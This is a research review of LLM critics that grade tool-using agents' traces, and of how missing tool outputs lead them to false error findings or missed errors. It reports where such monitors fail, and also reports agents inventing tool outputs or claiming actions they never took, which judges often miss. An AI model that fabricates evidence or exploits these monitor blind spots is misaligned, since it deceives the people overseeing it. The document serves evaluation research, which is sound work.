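# Reference solutions for LLM critics of tool-using agents, and the errors critics invent when context is missing

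## Critics, agent traces and reference solutions

An LLM critic is a large language model (LLM) that reads the record of another model's work and reports which steps contain errors. Much of the research on locating wrong steps deals with written mathematics. More recently, researchers have applied critics to agents, which are language models that work on a task over several steps and can call tools such as web search or a code interpreter. A final score shows that an agent's run failed but not where, and reading long records by hand to find the error is slow.

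An agent's step often depends on what a tool returned, such as a page of search results, and the trace given to the critic may omit that output. The critic then can't confirm a correct step and may report it as an error. This problem is mostly absent from written mathematics. One remedy for agents is to give the critic a reference solution, which lists the correct intermediate results. How much the critic needs it depends on what the trace includes.

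### What happens in one step, and what the trace keeps

Many agents run on a loop that researchers call ReAct: the model reasons in text, calls a tool, reads the output and reasons again. *ExComm* (2026), a paper from KAIST, Amazon AGI and Together AI about agents that work on the same problem in parallel, spells out a version of the loop in which the agent also keeps notes. It defines an agent as a triple

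A = (B, P, T)

where B is the agent's belief (a compact document of the facts it has so far, starting with the problem statement), P is its plan (a to-do list of steps done and steps remaining) and T is the set of tools. In one step the agent picks a task from P and carries it out in a ReAct loop, which leaves an execution log. It then updates B from the log and, where necessary, revises P. So one "step" in this sense can contain several tool calls.

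Suppose a question asks for the enrollment count of a clinical trial. The agent searches the registry, opens the trial's entry, reads the number 90 and writes it in its notes. Later steps work from the note, and the registry page may never appear again.

A trace is the step-by-step record of such a run (many papers say "trajectory"), and traces differ a lot in how much of the run they hold. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 fairly full traces using OpenTelemetry, a logging standard from ordinary software engineering. The standard breaks a run into spans, one for each logged operation, with fields for things like the model called, its output and any error message. The 148 traces contain 1,987 spans, and some traces were too long for the models of the time to take in whole. The critic in *ExComm* works from a much sparser record, which has two entries per step,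 one with the results of the agent's action and one with the changes to its notes. A record like that includes the text of a search result only if the agent's software writes it there.

Deshpande and colleagues sort agents' errors into types, including inventing a tool output that the agent never received and misreading one that it did receive. In either case, what the agent wrote doesn't match what the tool returned, so a critic needs to see both to find the error or rule it out.

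### Critics and judges, answers and solutions

A judge is a language model that gives an overall verdict on a piece of work, or prefers one piece to another, without having to locate an error, whereas a critic has to say which steps are wrong. The terms overlap in practice (*ExComm* classifies its own critic under "LLM-as-a-Judge"), but the tasks are quite different. A judge that has the correct final answer can compare it with the agent's answer without reading the trace, but a critic has to assess every step, including steps supported only by a web page.

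A critic can make two kinds of mistakes. A false error finding is a report of an error in a correct step, and a missed error is a real error that the critic does not report. When a run has already failed and the critic only has to name the agent and step that caused the failure, researchers call the task failure attribution.

Critics also differ in what they receive besides the trace. A reference answer is the correct final answer alone. A reference solution is a correct worked solution that includes the intermediate results. A critic or judge that gets neither is reference-free. A solution adds little to the answer for the clinical-trial question, which takes only one lookup. It adds much more for a question about a NASA photograph of two astronauts, which asks who in the astronaut group of the one who appears smaller spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes. The reference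 answer is "White; 5876". A critic that has only this answer cannot directly check whether the agent identified the right person in the photograph or found the right times for the other members of the group.

### GAIA

Both questions come from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presented 466 questions that people find simple, if tedious, and that the AI systems of the time mostly failed. Many require the agent to use the open web, and some come with a file, such as a spreadsheet, an image or an audio clip. One question includes a picture of a pint of ice cream and asks how much its butterfat content differs from the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020.

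The questions fall into three levels:

| Level | Questions | What a question typically takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | at most one tool and no more than five steps |
| 2 | 245 | roughly five to ten steps, combining different tools |
| 3 | 75 | any number of steps and tools |

These are loose definitions. The clinical-trial question counts as Level 1, though the annotator who wrote it listed eight steps.

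Every answer is a number, a few words or a short list, and a program scores it by near-exact match. To make sure each question had only one correct answer, Mialon and colleagues had two more annotators answer it independently. They fixed or dropped any ambiguous questions and reported a human success rate of 92%.

GAIA does not grade the trace, because different paths can lead to the same correct answer and Mialon and colleagues saw no simple way to grade them. They suggested that people or models might later grade the paths given the correct answer, since checking a result is often faster than deriving it.

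The people who wrote the questions in *GAIA* also recorded how they solved them, which gives a critic something to start from. The dataset card on Hugging Face lists a column of annotator metadata next to the final answers, and both columns are public for the validation questions but private for the test questions. A repackaged copy of the validation questions, also on Hugging Face, describes its field of annotator steps as containing "full human solution walkthroughs".

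It is less clear whether those steps amount to a reference solution. Mialon and colleagues' printed example, for the clinical-trial question, is mostly a list of clicks: search for the NIH site, open the top link, search for "h pylori acne", and so on, down to scrolling to the enrollment field and recording the number. Apart from the trial's dates, it states no intermediate results. That hardly matters for a question with a single lookup, but for the astronaut question, a list of clicks without the facts found along the way would help a critic little more than the final answer alone. Other walkthroughs may well record more.

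Agents now do far better on GAIA than in 2023, when GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* lists a CustomGPT.ai entry, dated 3 June 2026, at 93.36% on the private test questions, slightly above the human estimate. The company's announcement, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), gives the count as 281 of 301 questions. The leaderboard's maintainers have closed the version for the validation questions as "no longer informative". Princeton's page *Benchmark* reports lower scores for 15 agents, from 12.9% to 79.2%, but the runs are probably too different to compare directly with the leaderboard entry.

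The agents whose traces *ExComm* examines score far below the top of that range. They run on small models, and a single agent on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite answered 35.8% of the Level 1 questions in the sample and 5.9% of the Level 3 questions. Such traces contain many real errors for a critic to find, mixed in with correct steps it should leave alone.

### Finding the first wrong step

The critic's task in *ExComm* comes from mathematics. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) is a benchmark of 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematical problems, most of them at competition or Olympiad level. Human experts marked the first error in each solution, if there was one. The model under test receives a problem and a solution divided into steps s₀, …, sₙ₋₁. It must return the index of the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if every step is correct.

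The restriction to the earliest error avoids disagreement about whether later steps are "correct". If one step computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra after it may be valid but still use the wrong number.

Zheng and colleagues score a critic with

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions for which the critic names the right step, and b is the share of fully correct solutions that it clears. False error findings on correct solutions therefore show up directly, as 1 − b. A critic that finds a fault in every solution has b = 0 and scores zero, however many real errors it catches. One that gets 90% of the flawed solutions right but clears only half of the correct ones scores 0.64.

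The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, averaged 87.9 out of 100, and GPT-4o averaged 61.9. Both models are long out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) adopts the same task and measure.

The annotations also show why critics are useful, since a judge that compared only final answers would miss errors in the reasoning. Among solutions that reached the correct final answer, the experts found such errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems, the highest rate among the four sources.

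### Rechecking a derivation and rechecking a search result

Mathematics is still the easier case for a critic, as an example from Zheng and colleagues shows. The problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The third step of the solution relies on the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Using only the solution and some school trigonometry, one of the critics, QwQ-32B-Preview, tried θ = 30°, found that cos 150° is −√3/2 while cos 30° is positive, and correctly named that step as the first error.

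A critic that sees the statement "the registry lists an enrollment of 90" without the registry page cannot reason its way from the question to 90, because somebody entered that number on a website. The critic can judge whether 90 is plausible for this kind of trial, or rely on what it remembers from training. Memory is likely to be a poor guide, since Mialon and colleagues told their annotators to choose questions whose answers do not exist in plain text on the internet. But memory can supply some of the intermediate facts, because GPT-4 without tools answered a few of the web questions that way.

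Repeating the search does not always settle the matter either. Agents on GAIA retrieve live web results, and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives this as one reason why the same agent can get the same question right in one run and wrong in the next. Pages also change permanently, so answers that depend on them can go out of date, unlike a proof. In July 2026 the Hugging Face user anivenu audited GAIA's validation questions in *GAIA-Verified*. Of the 165 questions counted in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the audit kept 147 and corrected the answers to nine. anivenu attributed the problems mainly to outdated web evidence and the wording of the questions.

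The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Some GAIA questions are self-contained puzzles, and others rest on an attached file that a critic could open for itself. About 76% need web browsing, according to the repackaged copy on Hugging Face. Hard mathematics can also be difficult to check even when everything needed is on the page. The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level training, yet they hesitated when they were unsure how a problem should be solved, which slowed them down and made their labels less reliable. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave the reference solutions to the annotators, though not to the models under test. They still had to discard about 30% of the model-written solutions, largely because too few annotators agreed.

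However, a reference solution helps in a different way in each setting. For a hard derivation, it saves the reader some work that an able enough reader could do alone. If a search result is missing from the trace, the reference supplies evidence that the reader could not recover from the trace itself.

*ExComm* (May 2026) adapts the ProcessBench critic to agents and, among other changes, gives it a reference solution. The reason given in the appendix is that, on benchmarks like GAIA, a critic without the necessary intermediate results is "prone to misjudgment due to missing context". No experiment accompanies this claim, and it is unclear whether "misjudgment" means false error findings, missed errors or both.

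The claim is about the critic's accuracy, not the agent's. GAIA scores an agent by matching its final answer to the reference answer, without using a critic, so a critic's misreadings of the traces would not change the agent's score. They would distort statistics that depend on the critic's findings, such as the rates *ExComm* reports for agents correcting their own errors before they answer.

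## How a missing tool output becomes a false error finding

The "missing context" that *ExComm* warns of does harm when a tool output reaches the agent but not the critic. If the output reaches neither, the agent's claim really is baseless, and the critic is right to object.

### Where outputs drop out

Some logs never contain the tool outputs. Who&When, a benchmark for failure attribution, records what each agent wrote but leaves out the prompts, earlier messages and tool results the agent was working from. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed the benchmark's 184 failed runs and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from such a log. For one run with an ambiguous cause, they restored the missing inputs by running the original system again, and could then trace the failure to a single step. To collect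 traces for their own benchmark, they put a small program between the agents and the model to copy every request, response and tool interaction.

Other logs record tool calls without their results. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) renders the same runs in several reduced forms, one of which keeps the name and arguments of each tool call but omits the output. A critic reading that form can see what the agent searched for but not what it found.

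Summaries are a less obvious case, because the trace still looks complete. *EVIDENT* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a judge in which a model first extracts the evidence from a screenshot and later stages check the agent's answer against that extract. In one run, the agent recommended a piece of furniture and mentioned its round tabletop and slim legs. The product photo supports both details, and the human annotator marked the run a success. But the extract omitted the visual details, so the later stages classified the answer as ungrounded.

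Traces are often so long that someone has to cut them. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports raw traces of up to about 638,000 tokens, while several of the models it tested as fault detectors accept at most 131,000.

Long outputs also cause problems earlier, while the agent is running. The harness (the software that runs the agent's tools and controls what text reaches the model) can either cut a long output to a fixed budget and paste it into the model's context, or save it to a file and return a pointer or a short preview. According to *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026), production harnesses now save it to a file. The paper's experiments used a geochemistry simulator whose reports run to 846,800 characters. In one condition the agent got the report cut to 100,000 characters, and in another it got a table of contents and could open the lines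 it chose.

If a log contains a pointer to a file but doesn't record what the agent later opened, a critic can't tell whether the agent read the file or ignored it. Agents do ignore such files. With the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the simulator's report unopened in 42–60% of runs, usually answering from a smaller file that they had told the simulator to write.

### An invented example

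In this made-up example, an agent must find the number of years between a bridge's opening and the year a nearby town's population passed 50,000.

| Step | What the agent wrote | What the search returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge opened in 1931 | A local history page giving 1931 |
| 2 | The town passed 50,000 inhabitants in 1964 | A census table giving 1964 |
| 3 | 1964 − 1931 = 33 | (no search) |

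All three steps are correct. The critic receives the middle column but not the right-hand one. It can redo the subtraction in step 3 and confirm it. For step 1 it has only the agent's claim, and the date it learned in training is 1929, perhaps because construction began that year. It reports an error in step 1 and gives 35 as the correct answer. If the critic had received the history page, it would have had a reason to question the 1929 date instead of the agent's.

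A false finding here doesn't require a wrong memory, because a critic with no memory of the bridge could still flag the step.

### Treating an unsupported claim as invented

A critic that finds no source for 1931 in the trace can conclude that the agent made the number up. Some instructions encourage this by treating unsupported claims and invented ones alike. *DeReAct* (2026) uses a judge on GAIA runs and tells it to mark the evidence as incomplete if the answer is "invented, guessed, or contains claims not supported by information in the trajectory". Grouping them does little harm there because the judge reads the complete trace. If the search results were missing, a judge following the same instruction would mark the evidence as incomplete for almost every answer that rests on a web page.

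The judge prompt in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), for agents in industrial settings, carries more of this risk. It defines a hallucination as, among other things, a statement not grounded in the provided input. The prompt has slots for the question, a description of the expected answer, and the agent's thinking and final response, but none for tool outputs. A judge that applied the definition literally would have to flag a correct sensor reading as a hallucination unless the tool's output appeared in one of those slots.

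Neither work measures how often this happens. The closest measurement comes from a different task, checking whether the references in scientific papers exist. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) let language models make up to five bibliographic database lookups per reference. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although real papers are routinely missing from one database or another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged about 3.4 times as many genuine references with lookups as without them. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references without lookups and 48% with access to three databases. Kim and colleagues blame the way the models used the lookups, not tool access itself, and recommend treating absence from a single source as uncertain.

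Human reviewers make a related mistake when they see a faulty version of the evidence. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), an interface garbled currency amounts in customer-support answers, which led annotators to raise flags in 139 of 1,025 audited answers.

### Trusting memory over a retrieved fact

In the bridge example, the critic already has a specific answer that conflicts with the search result. The literature has more on a related problem, where the fact is too recent to be in the critic's training data.

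Kim and colleagues tested this directly by giving twelve language models references without any lookup tools and asking which were fabricated. The main test used mostly papers from 2021 to 2023, and a supplement added 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the genuine older papers and 75.9% of the newer ones. It was one of eight models that wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the newer papers. Kim and colleagues describe the models with earlier training cutoffs as flagging everything unfamiliar.

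The two models with the latest cutoffs did far better, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagging 12.0% of the recent genuine papers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagging 7.3%. This may be only because they saw those papers in training, though Kim and colleagues call their evidence on this preliminary. The absolute rates also depend heavily on wording, since rephrasing the prompt moved a single model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Reminding a model of its cutoff date reduced the false accusations, mostly because the model then declined to answer.

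*HALLMARK* shows the direction of the error more clearly than most work on outdated knowledge. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that fact-checking performance was much lower on claims from after 2025 than on claims from before 2024, but a fall in overall performance doesn't show whether the models rejected true claims or accepted false ones. Models make both errors. *CLEV* (2025) describes a judge assessing an answer about the last American football game between the Patriots and the Dolphins. The answer gave a date in January 2023 and the reference answer gave one in November 2024, but the judge approved the outdated answer.

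That judge had been given the right date, so a judge can rely on its memory even over supplied evidence. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges followed a swapped reference answer reliably when it agreed with their own beliefs and much less reliably when it did not. *Task Matters* (2025) found a milder version of this in GPT-4o, which agreed with a human annotator less than human annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the disagreements came from GPT-4o relying on what it already believed. A judge that sometimes overrules a reference answer has even less reason to accept an agent's bare statement that a bridge opened in 1931.

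GAIA's questions date from 2023, which recent critics' training data should cover. Facts newer than the training data are therefore probably a smaller problem there than obscure facts that a critic has learned only partially. None of these studies isolates such obscure facts.

### Blaming a visible step for a hidden fault

A critic can also be right that the agent made an error but wrong about which step contains it. If the census table in step 2 instead described the surrounding district, and the town itself reached 50,000 in 1958, the correct answer would be 27. A critic told that 33 is wrong, but shown only what the agent wrote, would find nothing odd about 1964 or the subtraction. The only claim it would question is the bridge's date, so it would blame step 1, which is correct, and miss the error in step 2.

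The critic's instructions can make this more likely. The prompt in *ExComm* requires the critic to report at least one uncorrected factual error whenever the agent's final answer differs from the reference answer. The rule makes sense, because some error must have caused the wrong answer and *ExComm*'s critic can consult a reference solution. Under the same rule, a critic without a reference solution would have to choose a step even when the text that reveals the fault is missing.

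Zhu and Pu generated runs in which a chain of components has to update a particular record. In the 216 faulty runs, one component passes on a valid reference to the wrong record. Later components resolve the reference correctly and update that record, and a final check then fails. Five recent models read each run and had to identify the event that introduced the fault. When the trace omitted tool results and most other content, 97.9% of their answers named the update of the wrong record, which is the visible symptom. For two versions of the trace restricted to fields from common logging standards, the figures were 99.0% and 98.7%.

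The component that performed the update did what its input called for, so a critic that blames it reports a false error and misses the real one. However, the runs are synthetic, and the reduced traces hide the components' own choices as well as the tool results. The figures therefore show that critics blame the visible symptom when the cause is hidden, but not how often missing tool outputs alone would lead them to do so.

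### Two traces that look the same

There is a limit to what better critics can do about false error findings, and it follows from a short argument.

Write V(τ) for the part of a trace τ that the critic sees. Whatever goes on inside the critic, its verdict depends on V(τ) and perhaps on chance. Now take a sound trace τ₁ and a faulty trace τ₂ that look the same to it:

V(τ₁) = V(τ₂), so P(flag | τ₁) = P(flag | τ₂) = p

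The critic makes a false error finding on the sound trace with probability p and misses the error in the faulty one with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for every critic, so greater capability cannot lower both on such a pair. A stricter critic has a higher p, so it misses fewer errors but makes more false findings.

Suppose one agent read 1931 on the bridge's history page, while another got no search results and correctly guessed 1931. If the traces omit the search results, they can match word for word, though only the second agent invented its evidence. The critic can't use its memory of the bridge to tell them apart, because that memory is the same in both cases. Memory can still help across many different questions, where the traces differ and the critic may recall which values are correct.

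In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tests judges that see only the user's request and the agent's final reply, using a simulated customer-support desk. He started from correct runs and introduced one fault into each copy, for example a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six fault types leave the final reply unchanged. A judge built on a 14-billion-parameter model flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with those faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs equally often. With randomness in the model's output switched off, it gave both runs in each of the 151 pairs the same verdict, stated confidence and written reasons. The judge had therefore detected none of these faults, and the percentages show only how often it flags runs of that kind, whether or not they contain a fault.

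Mohammadi notes that the argument does not cover judges with tools, retrieval or access to the environment's state. Such a judge can look up what the trace omits. A reference solution is another outside source of information, at least about whether a value is correct.

A critic can also decline to answer. Zhu and Pu built pairs of faulty runs with different origins whose visible traces were identical down to the byte, and told the models to report insufficient evidence when the trace did not settle the origin. The models varied enormously on the fuller of these ambiguous traces:

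| Model | Named a single origin anyway | After an instruction to rule out alternatives first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

On sparser traces, where the gaps were more obvious, no model named an origin. Models seem more likely to produce unsupported findings when a trace looks nearly complete than when it is obviously missing a lot. The stricter instruction also had a drawback, because under it GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer 34.0% of the cases it could have settled, up from 24.3%.

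Missing evidence can also lead a critic to accept a wrong answer. In *GroundEval* (2026), an agent wrongly reported that a page did not exist, without fetching the document that would have shown otherwise. Two judges that saw the question and the agent's fluent answer, but no record of its tool use, scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found the same leniency when an omission made an outdated citation look current. Their judges checked whether an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. With only the opening summaries of both standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. It caught 1 of 24 when it also had an official-looking record that omitted the replacement and so listed the old standard as in force. A warning that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches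 for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms on correct citations.

These results do not contradict *ExComm*'s warning, because a missing search result is different from a record that wrongly shows no problems. Whether a gap leads to false findings or missed errors seems to depend on the critic, its instructions and what the gap looks like.

### How false findings add up

Even a modest rate of false findings can swamp the real ones, because most steps in a typical trace are correct. Take 100 steps of which 10 are wrong, and a critic that flags 60% of the wrong steps and 20% of the correct ones. (The numbers are illustrative.) It makes 6 real findings and 18 false ones, so only a quarter of its 24 findings are real. In general, if e is the share of steps that are wrong, r the share of wrong steps that the critic flags and f the share of correct steps that it flags,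 then

share of findings that are real = er / (er + (1 − e)f)

When real errors are rarer, false findings make up a larger share of a critic's flags. Kim and colleagues assumed that 2% of references in submitted papers are fabricated. At that rate, one in every 6 to 10 flags from their best checkers would be a real fabrication, and fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive. Small tests can hide the problem. When Mohammadi showed the same 14-billion-parameter model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged none of 100 correct runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, the share of flags that were real errors could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

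A critic that must name the first error has a second problem, because one false finding early in the trace ends the search. Suppose the first real error comes after 14 correct steps. If the critic's mistakes on different steps are independent, it gets past those 14 steps without a false finding with probability (1 − f)¹⁴. The table shows both calculations for three values of f, with e at 10% and r at 60% as before.

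| Correct steps flagged (f) | Findings that are real | Chance of passing 14 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 4% |
| 5% | 57% | 49% |
| 1% | 87% | 87% |

At f = 5%, even a critic that recognised every real error would name the right step in fewer than half of such traces.

Assuming that false findings occur independently is convenient but probably wrong here. Several steps may depend on the same missing page, and a critic that treats one unsupported claim as invented is likely to do the same with the next. At the same average rate of false findings, this clustering would leave more traces with none and concentrate them in the traces with the most missing outputs.

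## What hiding parts of a trace does to a critic's accuracy

A direct way to measure how missing evidence affects a critic is to give it the same runs twice, once complete and once with parts removed. Chen and colleagues did this with failed runs and measured how often the critic found the step that caused the failure. Mohammadi also included correct runs, so he could count false alarms. Both found that critics do worse with less of the trace, but neither removed the tool outputs alone, which would be the closest test of the warning in *ExComm*.

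### Removing inputs and metadata from failed runs

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs of three agent systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has an orchestrator that directs a fixed set of specialists, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that works on software. The first two systems worked on questions from GAIA and from AssistantBench, another benchmark that requires browsing the web. Of the 220 failures, 147 were on GAIA questions.

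Three annotators who had built and debugged such systems marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They looked for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable, which isn't always the first wrong step. If one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check it, lets it pass, the annotators blame the checker, because the run could have recovered until then. People find this hard even with complete traces. On the annotators' first independent pass, agreement about the step was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

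Each trace has three parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Metadata | the task, the list of agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code |
| Inputs | what the acting agent received at each step, such as the task and messages from other agents |
| Outputs | what the agent wrote at each step, plus a log of any tool call with its arguments and result |

Chen and colleagues withheld the metadata, the inputs or both from two critics, with GPT-4o as the default model. One critic received the whole trace in a single prompt, and the other could open individual steps as needed. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the critic named the right agent, then the share in which it named the right step.

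| What the critic could see | Whole trace in one prompt | Opens steps as needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62% / 28% | 66% / 30% |
| No metadata | 55% / 21% | 57% / 23% |
| No inputs | 54% / 18% | 56% / 19% |
| Neither | 51% / 16% | 54% / 17% |

The paper's headline figure of 76% is the relative gain in step-level accuracy from 17% to 30%. One passage calls it a drop, but the drop from 30% to 17% is about 43%. Accuracy at naming the right agent drops less, by about 18%. A critic can often guess which agent was responsible from the agents' roles, but finding the exact step may require knowing what input each agent received. Without the inputs, a critic can't easily tell whether an agent reasoned badly or reasoned well from bad information.

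These critics also had the correct final answer, or the test results for software tasks, so knowing the answer did not make up for the missing context.

The experiment's implications for missing tool outputs are less clear. Logs of tool calls count as outputs in TraceElephant, so they stayed in the trace under every condition. Removing the inputs may still have removed some search results, because the logs cover only the tool calls that the recording software could observe, and a result missing from the logs might appear only in the next agent's input. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

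In the harshest condition, the critic may also not have known what the agents were trying to do, unless its own prompt repeated the question. The trace records the task in the metadata and usually in the inputs, and this condition removed both.

Chen and colleagues treat that condition as equivalent to the logs in Who&When. The same model's step-level accuracy is similar in both, at a reported 12.5–13.5% on Who&When and 16% in their condition. They also estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed, which is consistent with these results, but they don't explain how they identified those cases.

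Even with the complete trace, the better critic named the wrong step in 70% of runs. The step it named may still contain a real error that didn't decide the outcome, so not all of these are false error findings. Current models would probably score higher than GPT-4o, but it is unclear whether they would lose as much accuracy when the inputs are missing.

### Hiding later steps, and running the system again

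A critic can also lack the part of the trace that comes after the step it is assessing. Chen and colleagues tested a method that reveals a trace one step at a time and stops as soon as the critic blames a step. Its step-level accuracy was 17%, compared with 28% when the critic received the whole trace at once. Later steps can help because an early mistake, such as a bad division of the task, may show only when something else fails. In the Magentic-One runs, critics found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of the trace and 52% of those in the last third.

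The result may not generalize, though. On Who&When, revealing the trace one step at a time gave the best step-level accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that their own traces were too long for this method, since the prompt grows with each step.

No trace shows what would have happened if one step had gone differently. To find out, Chen and colleagues gave a critic the means to run the original system again. It works as follows:

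1. The critic picks up to three suspect steps and writes down what each should have produced.
2. It replays the run up to a suspect step and changes the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected mistake.
3. It watches the next three steps to see whether the agent now does what the critic expected and whether the old problem returns.

Step-level accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about six of the 220 runs, which the paper calls a 10% improvement. The gain appeared in all three systems, but it is small enough that some of it could be noise. Accuracy in naming the agent hardly changed, from 65.9% to 66.7%.

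### Counting false alarms on correct runs

Mohammadi's simulated customer-support desk includes 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. The correct runs make it possible to measure how often a critic finds fault with a successful run, which TraceElephant does not allow because it has no successful runs. A fixed script produced the correct runs, and the faulty ones are altered copies that a program executed again, so the tool outputs are the simulated desk's real responses and every label is exact.

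The 14-billion-parameter model flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs when it saw only the request and the reply, and none when it checked every step. The reply-only prompt included a warning that not being able to see the steps "is not evidence of a failure". The warning may have reduced the number of false flags, but it didn't eliminate them.

The false alarms were concentrated in three situations. The model flagged 13 of 17 correct full refunds, 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee deducted, and 10 of 16 cases where the shop had already refunded the order. It flagged none of the 50 other cases that the agent had correctly passed to a human instead of paying.

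This unevenness makes the usual measure, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, misleading. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from. He calls the result paired discrimination:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their correct originals flagged)

A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and none of the originals, and 0 if it flags all runs or none.

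One of the six faults, in which the agent refunds the full price although the eligibility check authorised a smaller amount, shows why the pairing matters. The reply-only judge flagged 76% of these runs, but it flagged the correct originals exactly as often, so Δ is 0, as it must be when the reply is identical in both. Subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate of 33% from the 76% would wrongly suggest that it had detected many of the faults. This fault can occur only in refunds with a restocking fee, and the judge flags most of those even when they are correct.

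Over all six faults, the reply-only judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but its Δ was only 0.16. The critic that checked every step flagged 86% and had a Δ of 0.83. (The Δ figures use the 251 faulty runs whose originals were among the 100 correct runs.)

### Separating the view from the instruction

The reply-only judge and the step-checking critic differed in both the information they received and the instructions in their prompts. Mohammadi later ran all four combinations of information and instructions on the same model, after publishing his predictions. He also added the missing originals, which brought the number of correct runs to 141.

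| The model sees | Instruction | Correct runs flagged | Δ when the fault leaves the reply unchanged | Δ when the fault changes the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Every step | judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Every step | check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The model raised no false alarms when it could see the steps, whichever instruction it had. When it saw only the reply, changing the instruction made no statistically clear difference to false alarms. The instruction did affect how many errors the model missed. In one kind of fault, the agent looks up the order a second time when it should read the refund policy. The model could see the evidence under both instructions, but it caught all 50 of these runs when told to check each step and only 6 of 50 when told to judge the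 reply.

This is good evidence that hiding most of a trace can cause false error findings, at least for this model. It doesn't show which part of the trace matters, because the full view adds the agent's thoughts, tool calls and tool outputs all at once. The exact rates are also unstable. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, false alarms on the original 100 correct runs fell from 33 to 23.

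Scripted runs are also tidier than real ones. As a rough check, Mohammadi had the same 14-billion-parameter model act as the agent in 60 further runs and labelled them with a rule-based program, which found no fault in 47. The reply-only judge flagged 18 of those 47, while the step-checking critic flagged 4, each of which contained a repeated call. Of the 13 runs the program faulted, the reply-only judge flagged 11 and the step-checking critic only 6. In most of the runs the step-checking critic missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order but replied as if it had resolved the issue. The program can't detect two of the six kinds of fault, so some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors. Even so, seeing the steps seems to have led to fewer false findings but more missed errors.

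### False findings with the evidence in view

A full trace doesn't help every critic. Mohammadi gave the same view and the same step-checking instruction to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It flagged all 100 correct runs and 297 of the 300 faulty ones, so its Δ was about zero.

This model was surprisingly good at finding the faulty step, naming the exact step in 74% of the faulty runs, against 72% for the 14-billion-parameter critic. The larger model leads by 84% to 78% if we exclude runs that stop too early, where it is debatable which step to blame. On a benchmark of only failed runs, the two critics would look similar, even though one of them finds fault with everything. High accuracy in failure attribution is therefore weak evidence that a critic will not find fault with correct work.

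The larger model, for its part, missed most runs in which the agent follows the procedure but adds an invented statement to its reply, for example that it has cancelled the customer's subscription when no tool output mentions one. When shown every step, the critic caught 9 of 50 such runs, and eight of those nine involved the same sentence about a voucher. It usually went through the steps, found them in order and accepted the reply.

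*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports how often human reviewers rejected critics' findings about single steps. Open-weight models criticised agents that handled customer support or wrote data-science code. At each step, the critic received what the agent had received, including earlier tool outputs. Three experienced data scientists reviewed 1,131 steps that the critics had flagged and judged that 287 (25%) should not have been flagged. For another 289, they agreed that the step was wrong but found the critic's explanation wrong or inadequate.

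| Critic | Steps flagged | Share that were false findings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B, no separate reasoning | 248 | 13% |

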